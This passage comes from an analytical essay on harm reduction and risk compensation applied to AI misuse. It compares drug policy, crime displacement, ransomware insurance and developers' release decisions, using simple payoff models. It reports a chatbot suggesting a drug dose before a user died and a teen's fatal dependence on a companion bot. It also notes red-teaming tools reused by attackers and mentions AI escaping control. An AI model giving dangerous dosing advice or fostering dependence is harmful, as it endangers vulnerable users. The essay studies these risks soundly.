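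The comparison also breaks down over desert. Some opponents of harm reduction say that it shields drug users from consequences they have earned. Lindsay Brooke Porter replies that even if drug use is wrong, it isn't wrong enough to deserve HIV. Krieger finds this unconvincing, since nobody would execute an illegal drag racer, but many people would think the racer had no grounds for complaint if he died in a crash. Either way, the argument doesn't apply to victims of fraud, who did nothing to earn it.

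### Disagreement and unenforceable bans

Harm reduction also needs a reason for not simply stopping the activity. In *Disagreement, Unenforceability, and Harm Reduction* (2020), the philosopher Daniel Weinstock says the state should permit a practice that is harmless and ban one that is plainly wrong if the ban would work. Harm reduction is for practices in between, and he distinguishes two reasons a practice can fall there.

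One argument for harm reduction starts from reasonable disagreement. Supporters of legal sex work appeal to autonomy and consent, while opponents appeal to dignity and object to treating bodies as commodities. Weinstock thinks that reasonable people can hold either view, and that a ban would fail to respect those who think the practice acceptable. Weinstock therefore argues that the state should focus on making sex work less harmful instead of on whether it is right.

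The other is that a ban would not work or would do too much harm. Policing every casual drug user would require enough surveillance to destroy everyone else's privacy. People may also travel to places where the practice is legal. A failed ban can produce the worst outcome, in which the activity continues and the state has given up the means to regulate it.

Weinstock prefers the first justification. It fits the refusal to judge drug users that has marked harm reduction from the start, whereas someone who relies on the second still condemns the practice and would bring back the ban if enforcement became easier. The first justification also leaves room for moral limits. Weinstock borrows the philosopher Avishai Margalit's term "rotten" compromise for one that people should refuse even if accepting it would reduce harm. Such a refusal is hard to justify if the only objection to a ban is that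 it can't be enforced, because that reasoning favors dropping any ban that does more harm than good.

Fraud, sexual deepfakes and attacks on power grids are not matters of reasonable disagreement, since no respectable set of values permits emptying a stranger's bank account. The remaining argument, from unenforceability, does strongly support adaptation, because police cannot catch every fraudster and many work from other countries. But adaptation does not require dropping the ban. A government can teach people to recognise cloned voices and still prosecute those who clone them. Weinstock's worry about condoning the intolerable therefore has little force against adaptation to these crimes. His complaint that people who argue from unenforceability never stop wanting to stamp out the practice also has little force, because people should keep wanting to stamp out fraud.

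People reasonably disagree at an earlier stage, when a developer decides whether to make a model open-weight by publishing its parameters for anyone to download. Some stress research and independence from a few large companies, while others stress that nobody can undo a release. Weinstock's preferred justification can support a policy that permits some releases and works to limit the damage. But it fits less well here than it does for drugs or sex work, because much of this disagreement is about facts, such as how dangerous a given model is, and evidence could change people's minds.

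The claim that people will misuse AI anyway is a reason to protect their victims. It doesn't show that the state must tolerate the release of every model they could misuse, or that a limit on release would fail.

### Medicalised genital cutting

The hardest case for harm reduction is a professional offering a safer way to harm someone else. Female genital cutting, also called female genital mutilation, is any procedure that removes or injures parts of the female genitals for non-medical reasons. A girl's risk of undergoing it is about a third of what it was in 1990, according to Global Issues' *One in four female genital mutilation cases now carried out by health workers* (2025), but people in 30 countries still practise it and about four million girls a year are at risk. The practice has also moved into clinics. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Recommends Code to Outlaw Health Workers from Performing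 Female Genital Mutilation* reports that health workers cut an estimated 52 million of the girls and women alive today who have undergone it, or around a quarter.

Doctors who perform female genital cutting often defend it as harm reduction. *Medicalization of female genital cutting in Malaysia* describes their belief that they prevent the complications caused by traditional cutters, and that families would go back to those cutters if doctors refused. In the 1990s, a hospital in Seattle considered offering immigrant families a small symbolic nick in place of more severe cutting, but abandoned the idea after protests. Weinstock mentions this "Seattle compromise" as an attempt to deal with a ban that families could escape by taking their daughters abroad.

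The main medical bodies reject the argument. The World Health Organization wants professional codes to forbid health workers from performing the procedure, and FIGO, the international federation of gynaecologists, objects in its statement *Ending Female Genital Mutilation* to cutting "under the guise of harm reduction". Some of the objections are empirical. The WHO warns that medicalised cutting can cause more severe wounds, so it may not be safer. But the Malaysian study cites evidence that medicalised cutting has reduced harm where people practise the more serious forms.

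Opponents also fear that respected professionals will make the practice look legitimate and keep it going. This resembles the charge that syringe programmes encourage drug use, and the evidence is just as inconclusive. Kimani and Shell-Duncan (2018), in *Medicalized Female Genital Mutilation/Cutting*, say it is unclear whether medicalisation slows the decline of cutting. *Exploring support for medicalized female genital mutilation/cutting*, a study of migrant women in Italy, cites a later review by Bettina Shell-Duncan and others that found no evidence that medicalisation either ends the practice or perpetuates it. Shell-Duncan once supported medicalisation as harm reduction but has since revised that view.

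The moral objection would remain even if medicalisation were safer and had no effect on how long the practice lasts. The Malaysian study bases this objection on consent and reversibility. Most harm reduction is for people who can give informed consent, and most of its measures are reversible, but a child cannot consent to cutting and nobody can undo it. This test is too broad as it stands, since infants do not consent to vaccination either. Vaccination differs because it benefits the child, whereas cutting injures her for no medical reason. Weinstock considers the practice outside the range of reasonable disagreement.

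The same objection does not condemn most adaptation to AI. There too, a third party bears harm that they never agreed to, but the doctor in this case performs the injury. The closest AI equivalent would be a company that offered a sexual deepfake service with watermarks and an age check, on the grounds that its customers would otherwise use something worse. Most adaptation is more like treating girls who have already been cut, which the WHO says requires high-quality care, or warning a girl's teachers that she is at risk. For example, a service that removes deepfakes from the internet reduces the harm to victims without taking part in it.

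The case shows that "it will happen anyway" is not enough to justify a safer version of a wrong done to someone else. An AI company would be making the same argument as the doctors if it released a dangerous model because a rival was about to release a more dangerous one, and it would need a better reason.

### When users take the risk themselves

Some uses of AI are much closer to drug use. An adult who spends every evening talking to a companion chatbot, a program designed to act as a friend or partner, mainly risks their own time, money and peace of mind. Reasonable people disagree about whether such a relationship is sad, harmless or good, which is the kind of disagreement Weinstock has in mind. A ban would also be hard to enforce without reading people's private conversations, so both justifications for harm reduction apply.

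The comparison fits even better when someone asks a chatbot how to take drugs more safely. In a 2026 poll by KFF, a US health research organisation, about a third of adults had used chatbots for information on physical health in the past year. Some people ask about illegal drugs because they are afraid to ask a doctor. If the chatbot refuses, they may turn to a forum or to a friend who knows no more than they do. This traditional argument for harm reduction is plausible, but researchers have not yet measured where people go after a chatbot refuses or whether they come to more harm.

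A bad answer can also be worse than a refusal. In May 2025 a 19-year-old student in California asked ChatGPT about taking the sedative Xanax after a large amount of kratom, a plant-based drug with opioid-like effects. ChatGPT warned that the combination was dangerous and then suggested a dose. The student died hours later with both drugs and alcohol in his system, and his parents sued OpenAI in 2026. A warning followed by a dose can suggest that someone has assessed and controlled the risk. People may then take more risk, believing in a protection that does not exist, as with the early marketing of heroin.

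A helpline for people who have become too attached to a chatbot would be adaptation in Bernardi and colleagues' sense, but changing the chatbot's answers would not, because that alters the AI system itself. The drug studies are a reasonable guide to how users might respond to either measure, since the person protected is also the person at risk. As with drugs, dependence can complicate consent, because someone who feels unable to get through a day without a chatbot has less control over how much they use it.

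The argument for respecting a user's choice is much weaker when the user is a minor. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot made by Character.AI. A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that his mother's product liability claims could proceed, and California has since passed a law that requires companion chatbots to refer users in crisis to help. The boy was the person at risk, but few people would say that he had accepted the risk in the way an adult might. The argument for protecting a minor is no weaker than it is for an adult, and it can justify restrictions, such as age limits, that would be paternalistic for adults.

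### An offset that falls on other people

Who bears the harm also affects how much an offset matters. People who choose an offset at their own risk may be better off by their own judgement, as the skier with the avalanche airbag was. For drugs, this defence covers a good part of the offset but never all of it, because some of the extra harm falls on families and neighbours, and dependence makes the choice less free.

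If a protective measure leads someone to take more risk, that person's consent doesn't justify any of the extra risk that falls on third parties. Suppose a town has two groups of residents of equal size, and fraud costs each group $100,000 a year. The first group gets a filter that stops 80% of its losses. An AI company notices that fraud is falling and releases a more capable model sooner than it otherwise would, and attempts at fraud rise by 25% across the town.

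| | Losses before | Losses with the filter, same number of attempts | Losses with the filter, 25% more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with the filter | $100,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| Group without it | $100,000 | $100,000 | $125,000 |
| Whole town | $200,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |

The filter should have saved $80,000 but saved $50,000, so the offset is 37.5%. The filter is a clear success in terms of total harm, but the second group loses $25,000 more than before and gets nothing in return. The skier both enjoys the extra skiing and runs the extra risk, so any net benefit goes to the person who took the risk. In the town, an offset well below 100% can hide a transfer of harm from one group to another.

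The company could still try to justify the release by arguing that the residents without the filter also use the new model and gain more from it than they lose. Societies accept risks to pedestrians from traffic partly because most pedestrians also benefit from cars. But the residents made no choice that the company could point to, so it would have to show that they do gain overall.

The people who receive the filter have a strong claim to it, whatever it does to anyone else's incentives. King asks readers to imagine a special emergency team for drunk drivers who crash, and says that most people would see it as a harmful mixed message. If the team instead treated the people whom drunk drivers hit, hardly anyone would object, even if some drivers drank a little more because they knew that help was near. Withholding the team would leave victims without care in order to make drivers more careful.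 In the same way, a government that refused to help banks stop AI fraud, in the hope of keeping AI companies careful, would put its citizens' savings at risk to influence someone else's behavior.

The reply is right about the filter, but it does not settle what the company may do. The residents without a filter also have a claim, against the company that put them at greater risk. A government can honour both claims by supplying the filter and holding the company to the standard of caution it would have followed if there were no filter. Before the model comes out, the government could also give filters to the residents who lack them.

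## Why defences do not encourage attackers, and the exceptions

A sterile syringe makes injecting safer for the person who injects, but a phishing filter only makes phishing less likely to succeed, without making it any safer for the phisher. The nearest equivalent of a sterile syringe would be something that protects the phisher, such as a government's refusal to extradite hackers.

Better protection should usually lead to fewer attacks, whereas drug policy critics predicted that harm reduction would lead to more drug use. Protection can also send attackers to other targets, and in a few cases it gives them money or tools they would not otherwise have had.

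### The attacker's payoff

An attack is worth roughly

pG − c − E

to the attacker, where p is the chance of success, G is the gain from a success, c is the cost in money and effort, and E is the expected punishment. An attacker who cares only about the payoff goes ahead if it is above zero.

Suppose G is 100, p is 0.2, c is 5 and E is 3. The attack is worth 20 − 5 − 3 = 12. The target then improves its defences, which lowers p to 0.1 and raises c to 8. The attack is now worth 10 − 8 − 3 = −1, so a rational attacker gives up. If AI later does most of the work and cuts c to 1, the attack is worth 10 − 1 − 3 = 6, and a rational attacker goes ahead despite the better defences.

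Deterrence by denial makes an attack less likely to succeed or more costly to try, so it acts on p and c, while deterrence by punishment acts on E. Bernardi and colleagues match these to the two halves of what they call avoidance, but defences can also deter by denial, because phishers who learn that a filter works may stop sending e-mails.

The terms are also linked. *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008) assumes that a thief who fails goes to jail. Expected punishment is then the severity of jail times the chance of failure, so any measure that lowers p also raises E.

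The formula does not include the victim's suffering. If attackers did care about it, better care for victims could make them less restrained, much as a safer car makes a driver less careful. Some gangs promised in 2020 not to attack hospitals during the pandemic, but attacks on hospitals continued, so concern for victims was probably not restraining attackers much.

### Hidden and visible car trackers

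Some of the best evidence on deterrence by denial comes from car theft. Lojack is a hidden radio transmitter that police can activate and track after a car is stolen. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so stealing any car in the area becomes riskier.

*Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) studied how car theft changed as Lojack spread across the United States. Lojack arrived in Massachusetts in 1986 and had reached 12 markets by the end of 1994. In central cities, every three devices prevented about one theft a year, and other crimes did not change appreciably, according to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997). Boston's rate of car theft fell by half after Lojack arrived, though other things may have contributed to a fall that large. Buyers of the device and their insurers got less than a tenth of the benefit,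 and most of it went to other car owners.

In Mexico, Lojack moved some thefts to other states. Ford fitted it to certain new models in four states, and dealers advertised it, so thieves knew which cars to avoid. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) compared thefts before and after, using insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004. Simply comparing the four states with the rest of the country would have been misleading, because thieves who moved to other states would have raised the figures there. The risk of theft for protected cars fell by 48%, or about 119 fewer thefts a year. But thieves took about 22 more cars of the same models in states without Lojack, which offset 18% of the reduction. Thefts of other models in the four states showed no clear increase, which suggests that many thieves wanted parts for particular models.

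The 18% figure is less certain than it looks. In the 2008 version of the study, Gonzalez-Navarro concluded that most of the prevented thefts had reappeared in neighbouring states. Both versions found that the trackers deterred thieves, but they differ on how many of those thieves went elsewhere.

For AI misuse, the experience of the two countries suggests that it matters whether an attacker can see the protection. Phishers may avoid a company known for excellent filters and target its competitors instead. The false documents that Bernardi and colleagues suggest planting on servers are more like a hidden tracker. If thieves cannot tell which companies have planted them, files stolen from any company become less valuable.

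### Metal detectors and terrorism

Terrorists seem to have switched more readily than car thieves. American airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. The economist William Landes estimated that without the new screening there would have been between 41 and 67 more hijackings from 1973 to 1976, when 11 took place. His estimate, described in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005), counts only hijackings, so it leaves out any other attacks that terrorists may have switched to.

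*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) analysed quarterly figures on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988, using a statistical model in which a change in one type of attack could affect the others. Metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations. Fortified embassies similarly led to fewer hostage sieges and more assassinations in the long run. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* reports that Enders found that other complicated attacks replaced hijackings one for one.

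The replacement attack can also be worse than the original. In the 1970s, terrorists switched from hijackings to kidnappings, which caused more casualties (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023, *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*). By the end of the decade, hijackers had found ways around the metal detectors.

A review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley combined five studies of airport security. It found about 6 fewer hijackings per unit of time and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds, with no statistically significant effect on the total. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the detectors only moved terrorism around, because the studies largely examined the same events. Four of the five used data from 1968 to 1988, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime programmes. *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (Hsu and Apel, 2015) followed the groups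 that had attacked aviation before the detectors came in, and found that some other kinds of attack became more common and some less.

Most hijackers were not terrorists, and those who were not were easier to deter. Dugan and colleagues studied the time between attempts in 828 hijackings before 1986. Metal detectors and police at checkpoints made new attempts less frequent, but a separate analysis of terrorist hijackings found no significant effect from the policies in the study. People who hijacked planes for ransom or to get to Cuba responded to their chances of success. Most cybercriminals also want money, so they are probably more like these hijackers than like terrorists.

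Dugan and colleagues also found that successful hijackings led to more attempts, while failed ones did not. In earlier work they summarise, each successful hijacking for extortion in the United States led to two more attempts on average. A defence that makes an attack fail may therefore also prevent imitations. The payoff formula leaves out this benefit because it covers only one attack at a time.

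### How often crime moves elsewhere

Ordinary crime moves less often than the airport studies might suggest. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks and lighting. The evaluations included 572 tests for displacement, because many tested for more than one kind. Displacement appeared in 26% of the tests, while 27% found that crime fell beyond the places or targets that the measure protected. When crime moved, the increase elsewhere was on average smaller than the original reduction.

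The even balance depends heavily on tests of whether crime moved to another place. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports that 272 of the 572 tests were of this kind, and that benefits spread in 37% of them. The other 300 tests looked for a change of target, method, time or type of crime. Displacement appeared in 28% of those and spreading benefits in 17%. Changes of target and method matter most online, because attackers can reach a firm on another continent as easily as one next door.

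There are other reasons to expect more displacement in cybercrime. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says that opportunists tend to give up when a crime becomes harder, whereas career criminals and people who steal for money look for a similar crime to commit instead. Offenders also prefer places and methods they know, but AI could weaken that preference by making unfamiliar methods easier to learn. Researchers also miss some displacement. For example, a study of burglary would not record that a burglar had switched to internet fraud.

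### Displacement, repeated attempts and encouragement

Displacement reduces the benefit of a defence but rarely eliminates it. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year on a group of firms, and 200 succeed. Better filters that halve the chance of success should prevent 100 of those successes if criminals keep trying as often. But if the filters also make 400 of the attempts no longer worthwhile, the result depends on what the criminals do instead.

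| The 400 attempts | Successes against firms with filters | Successes elsewhere | Total | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| Stop altogether | 60 | 0 | 60 | −40% |
| Half stop, half move to firms without filters | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0% |
| All move to firms without filters | 60 | 80 | 140 | 40% |

The offset is negative because the filters also deter attackers, so they do more good than their technical performance would suggest. Even if every deterred criminal moves elsewhere, there are fewer successes than the original 200. Total harm would rise only if each of the 80 successes elsewhere did more than 1.75 times the usual damage. The switch from hijacking to kidnapping shows that this can happen. As in the town where only half the residents had a fraud filter, the firms without filters are worse off whatever the total harm.

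Attackers may also respond to a defence by trying again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker who keeps going until one succeeds needs 1/p attempts on average, so cutting p from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the average from five to ten. A security team would then count twice as many attacks, even though the attacker succeeds no more often than before and has to spend more resources on failed attempts. The number of attempts is therefore a poor guide to whether defences encourage attackers.

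Encouragement would mean that protection gives someone a reason to attack who would otherwise have left everyone alone. A defence that only lowers p or raises c cannot do this. An attacker who moves to another target is taking a second choice, since they could have attacked that target all along. For protection to make crime more attractive, it has to raise G or p for some attack, or lower c or E. (An attacker can also be mistaken about the options, and a blocked route may lead them to discover a better one.)

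### Ransoms and insurance

Insurance can raise G. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, so the attacker's gain is the ransom. An insurer that reimburses ransoms may increase it. In a 2021 interview, a representative of the ransomware gang REvil called insured organisations "one of the tastiest morsels". The claim is plausible, although criminals have reasons to boast.

Dutch data support part of this claim. *Ransomware Economics* (Meurs and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 480 attacks, using records from the police and a firm that helps victims recover. Insured victims were no more likely to pay than uninsured ones, but those who did pay paid 2.8 times as much. If an insured firm agrees to a larger ransom because its insurer will cover it, that is moral hazard in the strict sense. However, the study cannot fully rule out that insured firms paid more because they had more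 to lose.

The Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank, was more sceptical in *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (2023). It found no compelling evidence that insured victims are much more likely to pay ransoms, and thought that people had overstated how often gangs choose victims because they are insured. But it accepted that gangs use insurance policies they find in stolen files to set their demands. Insurers also pay for negotiators and specialists who restore systems, both of whom can reduce what the attacker gets.

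These findings conflict less than they seem to. Neither study suggests that insurance makes a victim much more likely to pay, and both are consistent with larger ransoms. In the numerical example, suppose that a quarter of firms have insurance, that attackers can't tell which ones, and that insurance multiplies ransoms by 2.8. The average G rises from 100 to 145, and with AI-assisted costs the attack is worth 10.5 instead of 6. Because the insurance is hidden, uninsured firms become more attractive targets too, which is the reverse of Lojack's effect.

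Most remedies do not encourage attackers the way insurance that pays ransoms can. A bank that refunds a fraud victim gives the thief nothing extra. An insurer that pays to rebuild a firm's computers but refuses to pay ransoms doesn't raise G either. The danger comes from paying the attacker, which a policy can exclude. Whether insured firms also neglect their own security is a separate question.

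### Backups and data theft

Backups are a remedy that lowers G. A firm that can restore its files has little reason to pay for a decryption key, and in the Dutch data, victims with usable backups were far less likely to pay. But attackers can also steal the files and threaten to publish them, and backups don't help against that. Victims whose data was stolen were no more likely to pay, but their payments were 5.5 times as large. The criminal whom Anthropic reported in August 2025 relied on stolen data alone, without locking victims' files.

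The shift from locking files to publishing stolen ones is mostly displacement, but it is worse than ordinary displacement in two ways. First, publishing files harms not only the firm and the people who depend on it, as locking them does, but also the patients or customers whose details are in them, and restoring the system cannot undo that harm. Second, the new method also works on firms that have no backups, so if backups pushed criminals to discover it, attackers as a group could end up better off than before backups became common.

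It is hard to know whether that happened, because stolen secrets have always been useful for blackmail and gangs might have turned to them anyway. The possibility is a reason for firms to combine backups with measures that make stolen data less useful, such as keeping fewer records and encrypting the ones they keep. It is not a good argument against backups, because a firm without them faces both threats.

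### Defensive tools that attackers can use

Security teams often test a system by attacking it with the owner's permission, which they call red teaming. AI can now do much of this work. Bernardi and colleagues count AI that finds and fixes weaknesses as a defence, and they want governments to encourage companies to develop it and give defenders access. But criminals can also use a program that finds weaknesses, and when they do, it lowers c.

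Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says attackers are already using AI frameworks first designed for red teaming (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC does not think the tools give a typical attacker any new ability, but they work faster than a person, search more thoroughly, learn at once from their failures and cost little to run.

Who gains from such a tool depends on who acts on what it finds. Suppose a testing tool becomes public and cuts c from 5 to 1 for every attacker. If one firm uses it to repair its systems and reduces p from 0.2 to 0.05, the value of attacking that firm falls from 12, as in the original example, to 5 − 1 − 3 = 1. Another firm does nothing and becomes a better target than before, because an attack on it is now worth 20 − 1 − 3 = 16.

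Many firms may be careless at present. An attacker can run a tool against many organisations and ignore the failures, while a defender has to repair a system without breaking it. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Bernardi and colleagues propose that defenders use the most capable systems to fix weaknesses before similar systems become widely available. That would limit the problem, but it depends on decisions about who gets access to a model and when.

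### Punishment that provokes

Avoidance also has an exception, which comes from the threat of punishment. Governments must sometimes carry out a threat to keep it credible, and an attacker with a political cause may gain when they do. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler describe the American air raid on Libya in April 1986, which followed a bombing in West Berlin that killed US service personnel. After the raid, terrorist attacks on American and British targets jumped for about three months and returned to their earlier average within about a year. Retaliation can bring a group recruits and attention, which raises G by more than the threat raises E.

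This exception matters little for most cybercrime, because an ordinary fraudster has no cause that an arrest would advance. It could matter if a government retaliated against hackers who work for a foreign state.

### The rise in AI-assisted attacks in late 2026

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. The FBI had already warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one of the tools involved, which was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October. This rise could look like evidence that defences do not deter attackers, or even that they provoke them.

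The payoff example shows why that would not follow. It needs one more case, in which AI arrives and nobody has improved their defences.

| | Weak defences (p = 0.2) | Better defences (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI cuts costs | 12 (c = 5) | −1 (c = 8) |
| After AI cuts costs | 16 (c = 1) | 6 (c = 1) |

When attacks are cheaper, defences reduce the value of an attack from 16 to 6, as comparing the two columns shows. Someone who looks only at the better-defended firm may conclude that its defences failed, because the value of attacking it rises from −1 to 6 between the two rows, but cheaper attacks cause that rise.

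The NCSC's account fits the explanation that attacks have become cheaper. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. In the formula, that means a lower c and much the same G. Martin reports that the agency attributes the lower costs largely to attack frameworks that anyone can get, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses that attackers exploited were new, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The NCSC is worried about organisations that have neglected the basics, whereas if protection were encouraging attackers, attacks should grow most where protection had improved.

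The order of events could also wrongly suggest that repairs attracted attackers. Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, when officials had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the head of the NCSC notes that the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Attacks then rose in the autumn. The simplest explanation is that AI had made weaknesses easier for both attackers and defenders to find. The exception for defensive tools does apply here, since some of the attack software began as red-teaming software, but nobody has measured how much of the rise would have happened without that software.

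The size of the rise is also uncertain. The NCSC gives no count of attacks in its warning and says the current tools are noisy and easy to detect, so victims may be noticing attempts they would once have missed. A better test would compare organisations in the same months, when all faced the same cheap tools, to see whether the well-defended ones suffered fewer successful attacks and whether their neighbours suffered more.

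When attacks are cheaper, defences also have to be stronger to deter anyone. With c at 1 and E at 3, an attack worth 100 is unprofitable only if its chance of success is below 4%. Before AI cut the cost, a chance of just under 11% was low enough to deter attackers from the better-defended firm.

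## How protection affects developers' decisions to release models

AI developers usually don't want criminals to use their models, and may withhold a model for that reason. As society becomes better protected, that reason weakens, and a developer may release a more capable model, release it sooner or let more people use it. Protecting phishing victims gives phishers no similar new reason to attack, because phishers weren't holding back for the victims' sake.

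### Tobacco companies and "light" cigarettes

In the comparison with drugs, a developer is more like a supplier than a user. It makes the product and earns money from it, while much of the harm falls on other people. The studies of syringes and naloxone did not cover how dealers responded, but the tobacco industry's response is better documented.

For decades, cigarette makers sold "light" and "low-tar" brands, which gave off less tar when a machine smoked them. People took deeper or more frequent puffs than the machine did, and so inhaled more tar than the label suggested. In 2006, in the US government's case against Philip Morris and other companies, federal judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies knew this and still promoted the brands as less harmful, in order to keep smokers who might otherwise have quit.

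Light cigarettes show that a supplier can profit when customers think a product has become safer, and that it may exaggerate the improvement. An AI company could gain in the same way if businesses bought more AI because they trusted their own defences. But an AI company can also finish a model and decide not to release it because of the harm it might do. The tobacco case does not show how protection affects that decision, because the tobacco companies had not been limiting their sales out of concern for smokers' health.

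A developer can meet all four conditions for an offset, though it is least certain that fear of the harm deters the developer from releasing a model.

### A developer that counts half the harm

The skier with the avalanche airbag bore all the harm of skiing. The same example, with two changes, can describe a developer. Let c stand for how capable and how widely available the developer's models are, and let r be the share of the harm that adaptation prevents. The developer gains 10c, and society suffers harm of (1−r)·5c². The first change is that the developer counts only half of this harm, so its internalised share is 0.5. The second is that c cannot go above 4, because the developer has only so many chips and engineers. It picks the c that makes the following as large as possible:

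10c − 0.5·(1−r)·5c²

One more unit of c adds 10 to the gain and 5(1−r)c to the harm that the developer counts. The two are equal at c = 2/(1−r), so the developer chooses that amount or 4, whichever is lower. The table also shows a developer that counts all the harm and one that counts none.

| Internalised share | No protection (r = 0) | Half the harm prevented (r = 0.5) | Three quarters prevented (r = 0.75) |
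|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c = 1, harm 5 | c = 2, harm 10 | c = 4, harm 20 |
| 0.5 | c = 2, harm 20 | c = 4, harm 40 | c = 4, harm 20 |
| 0 | c = 4, harm 80 | c = 4, harm 40 | c = 4, harm 20 |

A developer that ignores harm already releases as much as it can, so protection cannot make it more reckless, and every improvement in protection reduces the harm. Protection does make a partly restrained developer more reckless. When protection prevents half the harm, the developer doubles its output and the harm doubles too, which is an offset of 300%. Protection must prevent more than three quarters of the harm before the total falls below its original level of 20.

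At every level of protection in the table, the developer that ignores harm does at least as much damage as the others, and with no protection it does four times as much as the developer that counts half the harm. This is therefore not an argument in favour of reckless developers.

Unlike the skier, the developer counts only half of the extra harm, which is a reason to combine protection with liability. With half the harm prevented, a developer that counted all of the remaining harm would cause harm of 10 instead of 40, though insurance might weaken the effect of liability. The example leaves out the benefits to people who use the models, which could well be larger than the harm.

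### Trammell's model of a catastrophe

The economist Philip Trammell has modelled the same problem for a catastrophe that would end everything the developer cares about. A lab chooses C, which measures how capable its AI is and how widely it is deployed. Other people have already done an amount S of safety work. The chance of survival is

P = e^(−C/S)

so it falls as C rises and goes up with S. The lab's payoff is zero in a catastrophe and C + k otherwise. The number k is how much better the lab considers a world without advanced AI than a catastrophe. The lab therefore maximises e^(−C/S)·(C + k).

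A small increase in C raises the payoff from survival by the proportion 1/(C + k) and reduces the chance of survival by the proportion 1/S. The lab stops where the two are equal, at C = S − k. (If S is less than k, it builds nothing.)

Suppose k is 1. With S at 2, the lab chooses C = 1 and the chance of survival is 61%. If other people double S to 4, the lab chooses C = 3 and the chance of survival falls to 47%. It would have risen to 78% if the lab had stayed at C = 1. Doubling S makes the lab double C + k, from 2 to 4. Because k stays at 1, C triples, so capability grows by a larger factor than safety. If k were 0, C would only double, and the chance of survival would be 37% both before and after the change in S.

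Trammell does not conclude that safety work usually backfires. The result depends on C having no upper limit. If the lab could not raise C above 3, raising S from 4 to 8 would increase the chance of survival from 47% to 69%. Trammell thinks aviation followed this pattern. Hardly anyone would fly if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so early improvements in safety led to more flying and more crashes. Later improvements reduced the risk, because pilots had little to gain by flying more recklessly. Labs also take time to respond, and until they do, the extra safety work reduces the risk.

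Trammell applies the same reasoning to heroin, guessing that if it were only as harmful as alcohol, more people would eventually use it than now drink, and it would kill more people than alcohol does. No data supports this guess, but it is compatible with the evidence on sterile syringes, which remove only one of heroin's dangers.

In the model, S is work that makes the AI itself safer. Adaptation can have the same effect if it makes a given level of capability less likely to lead to catastrophe. It is easier to imagine adaptation doing this for misuse, such as an attack with an engineered virus, than for an AI system that escapes human control.

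### Whether developers are holding back

One reader objected that the model applies only where there is "meaningful restraint", meaning that people do much less than they would if they weren't worried about safety. The reader saw little of this in AI and thought it might never appear, because the world could go at nearly full speed until it reached catastrophe or success. In that case, safety work would help without any offset. The developer in the table that always chooses c = 4 is in this position.

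Trammell largely agreed about the present but thought restraint had a good chance of appearing later, when companies could build systems with enormous potential benefits and large risks. In 2026 two developers showed some restraint by delaying the wide release of models because of what people might do with them. But a company that delays one model for a few months while it trains the next is not showing much restraint. An offset among developers is therefore now possible, but it probably cannot yet be large.

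Trammell advises preferring safety work on systems that companies were going to deploy anyway. Teaching staff to recognise phishing e-mails fits this advice, since current models can already write them and no developer is waiting for that training before releasing anything. Stockpiling protective equipment against engineered viruses fits it less well, because a developer might be more willing to publish a model that is good at biology if the stockpile existed. The stockpile could still be worth having, since a less careful developer might publish such a model without it.

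### Races between developers

Competition affects how much restraint there is for protection to loosen. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model states that compete over a risky technology and must decide whether to use it before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or one is far behind, the laggard does not use the technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and close together, the laggard cuts corners on safety to gamble for an advantage. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also concludes that when the competitors are not deploying the riskiest technologies, efforts to make those technologies safer will be "attenuated or reversed by risk compensation". The restraint condition applies here too, since greater safety can bring a technology into use only if someone was holding it back.

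Several theoretical models from 2026 are about the speed of AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies supported the idea. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when firms would slow down without a government forcing them. In their model, two firms each choose a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). A safety threshold, which can represent alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g, slower than racing. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any time. Firms are "pacing" when they stay level with the threshold.

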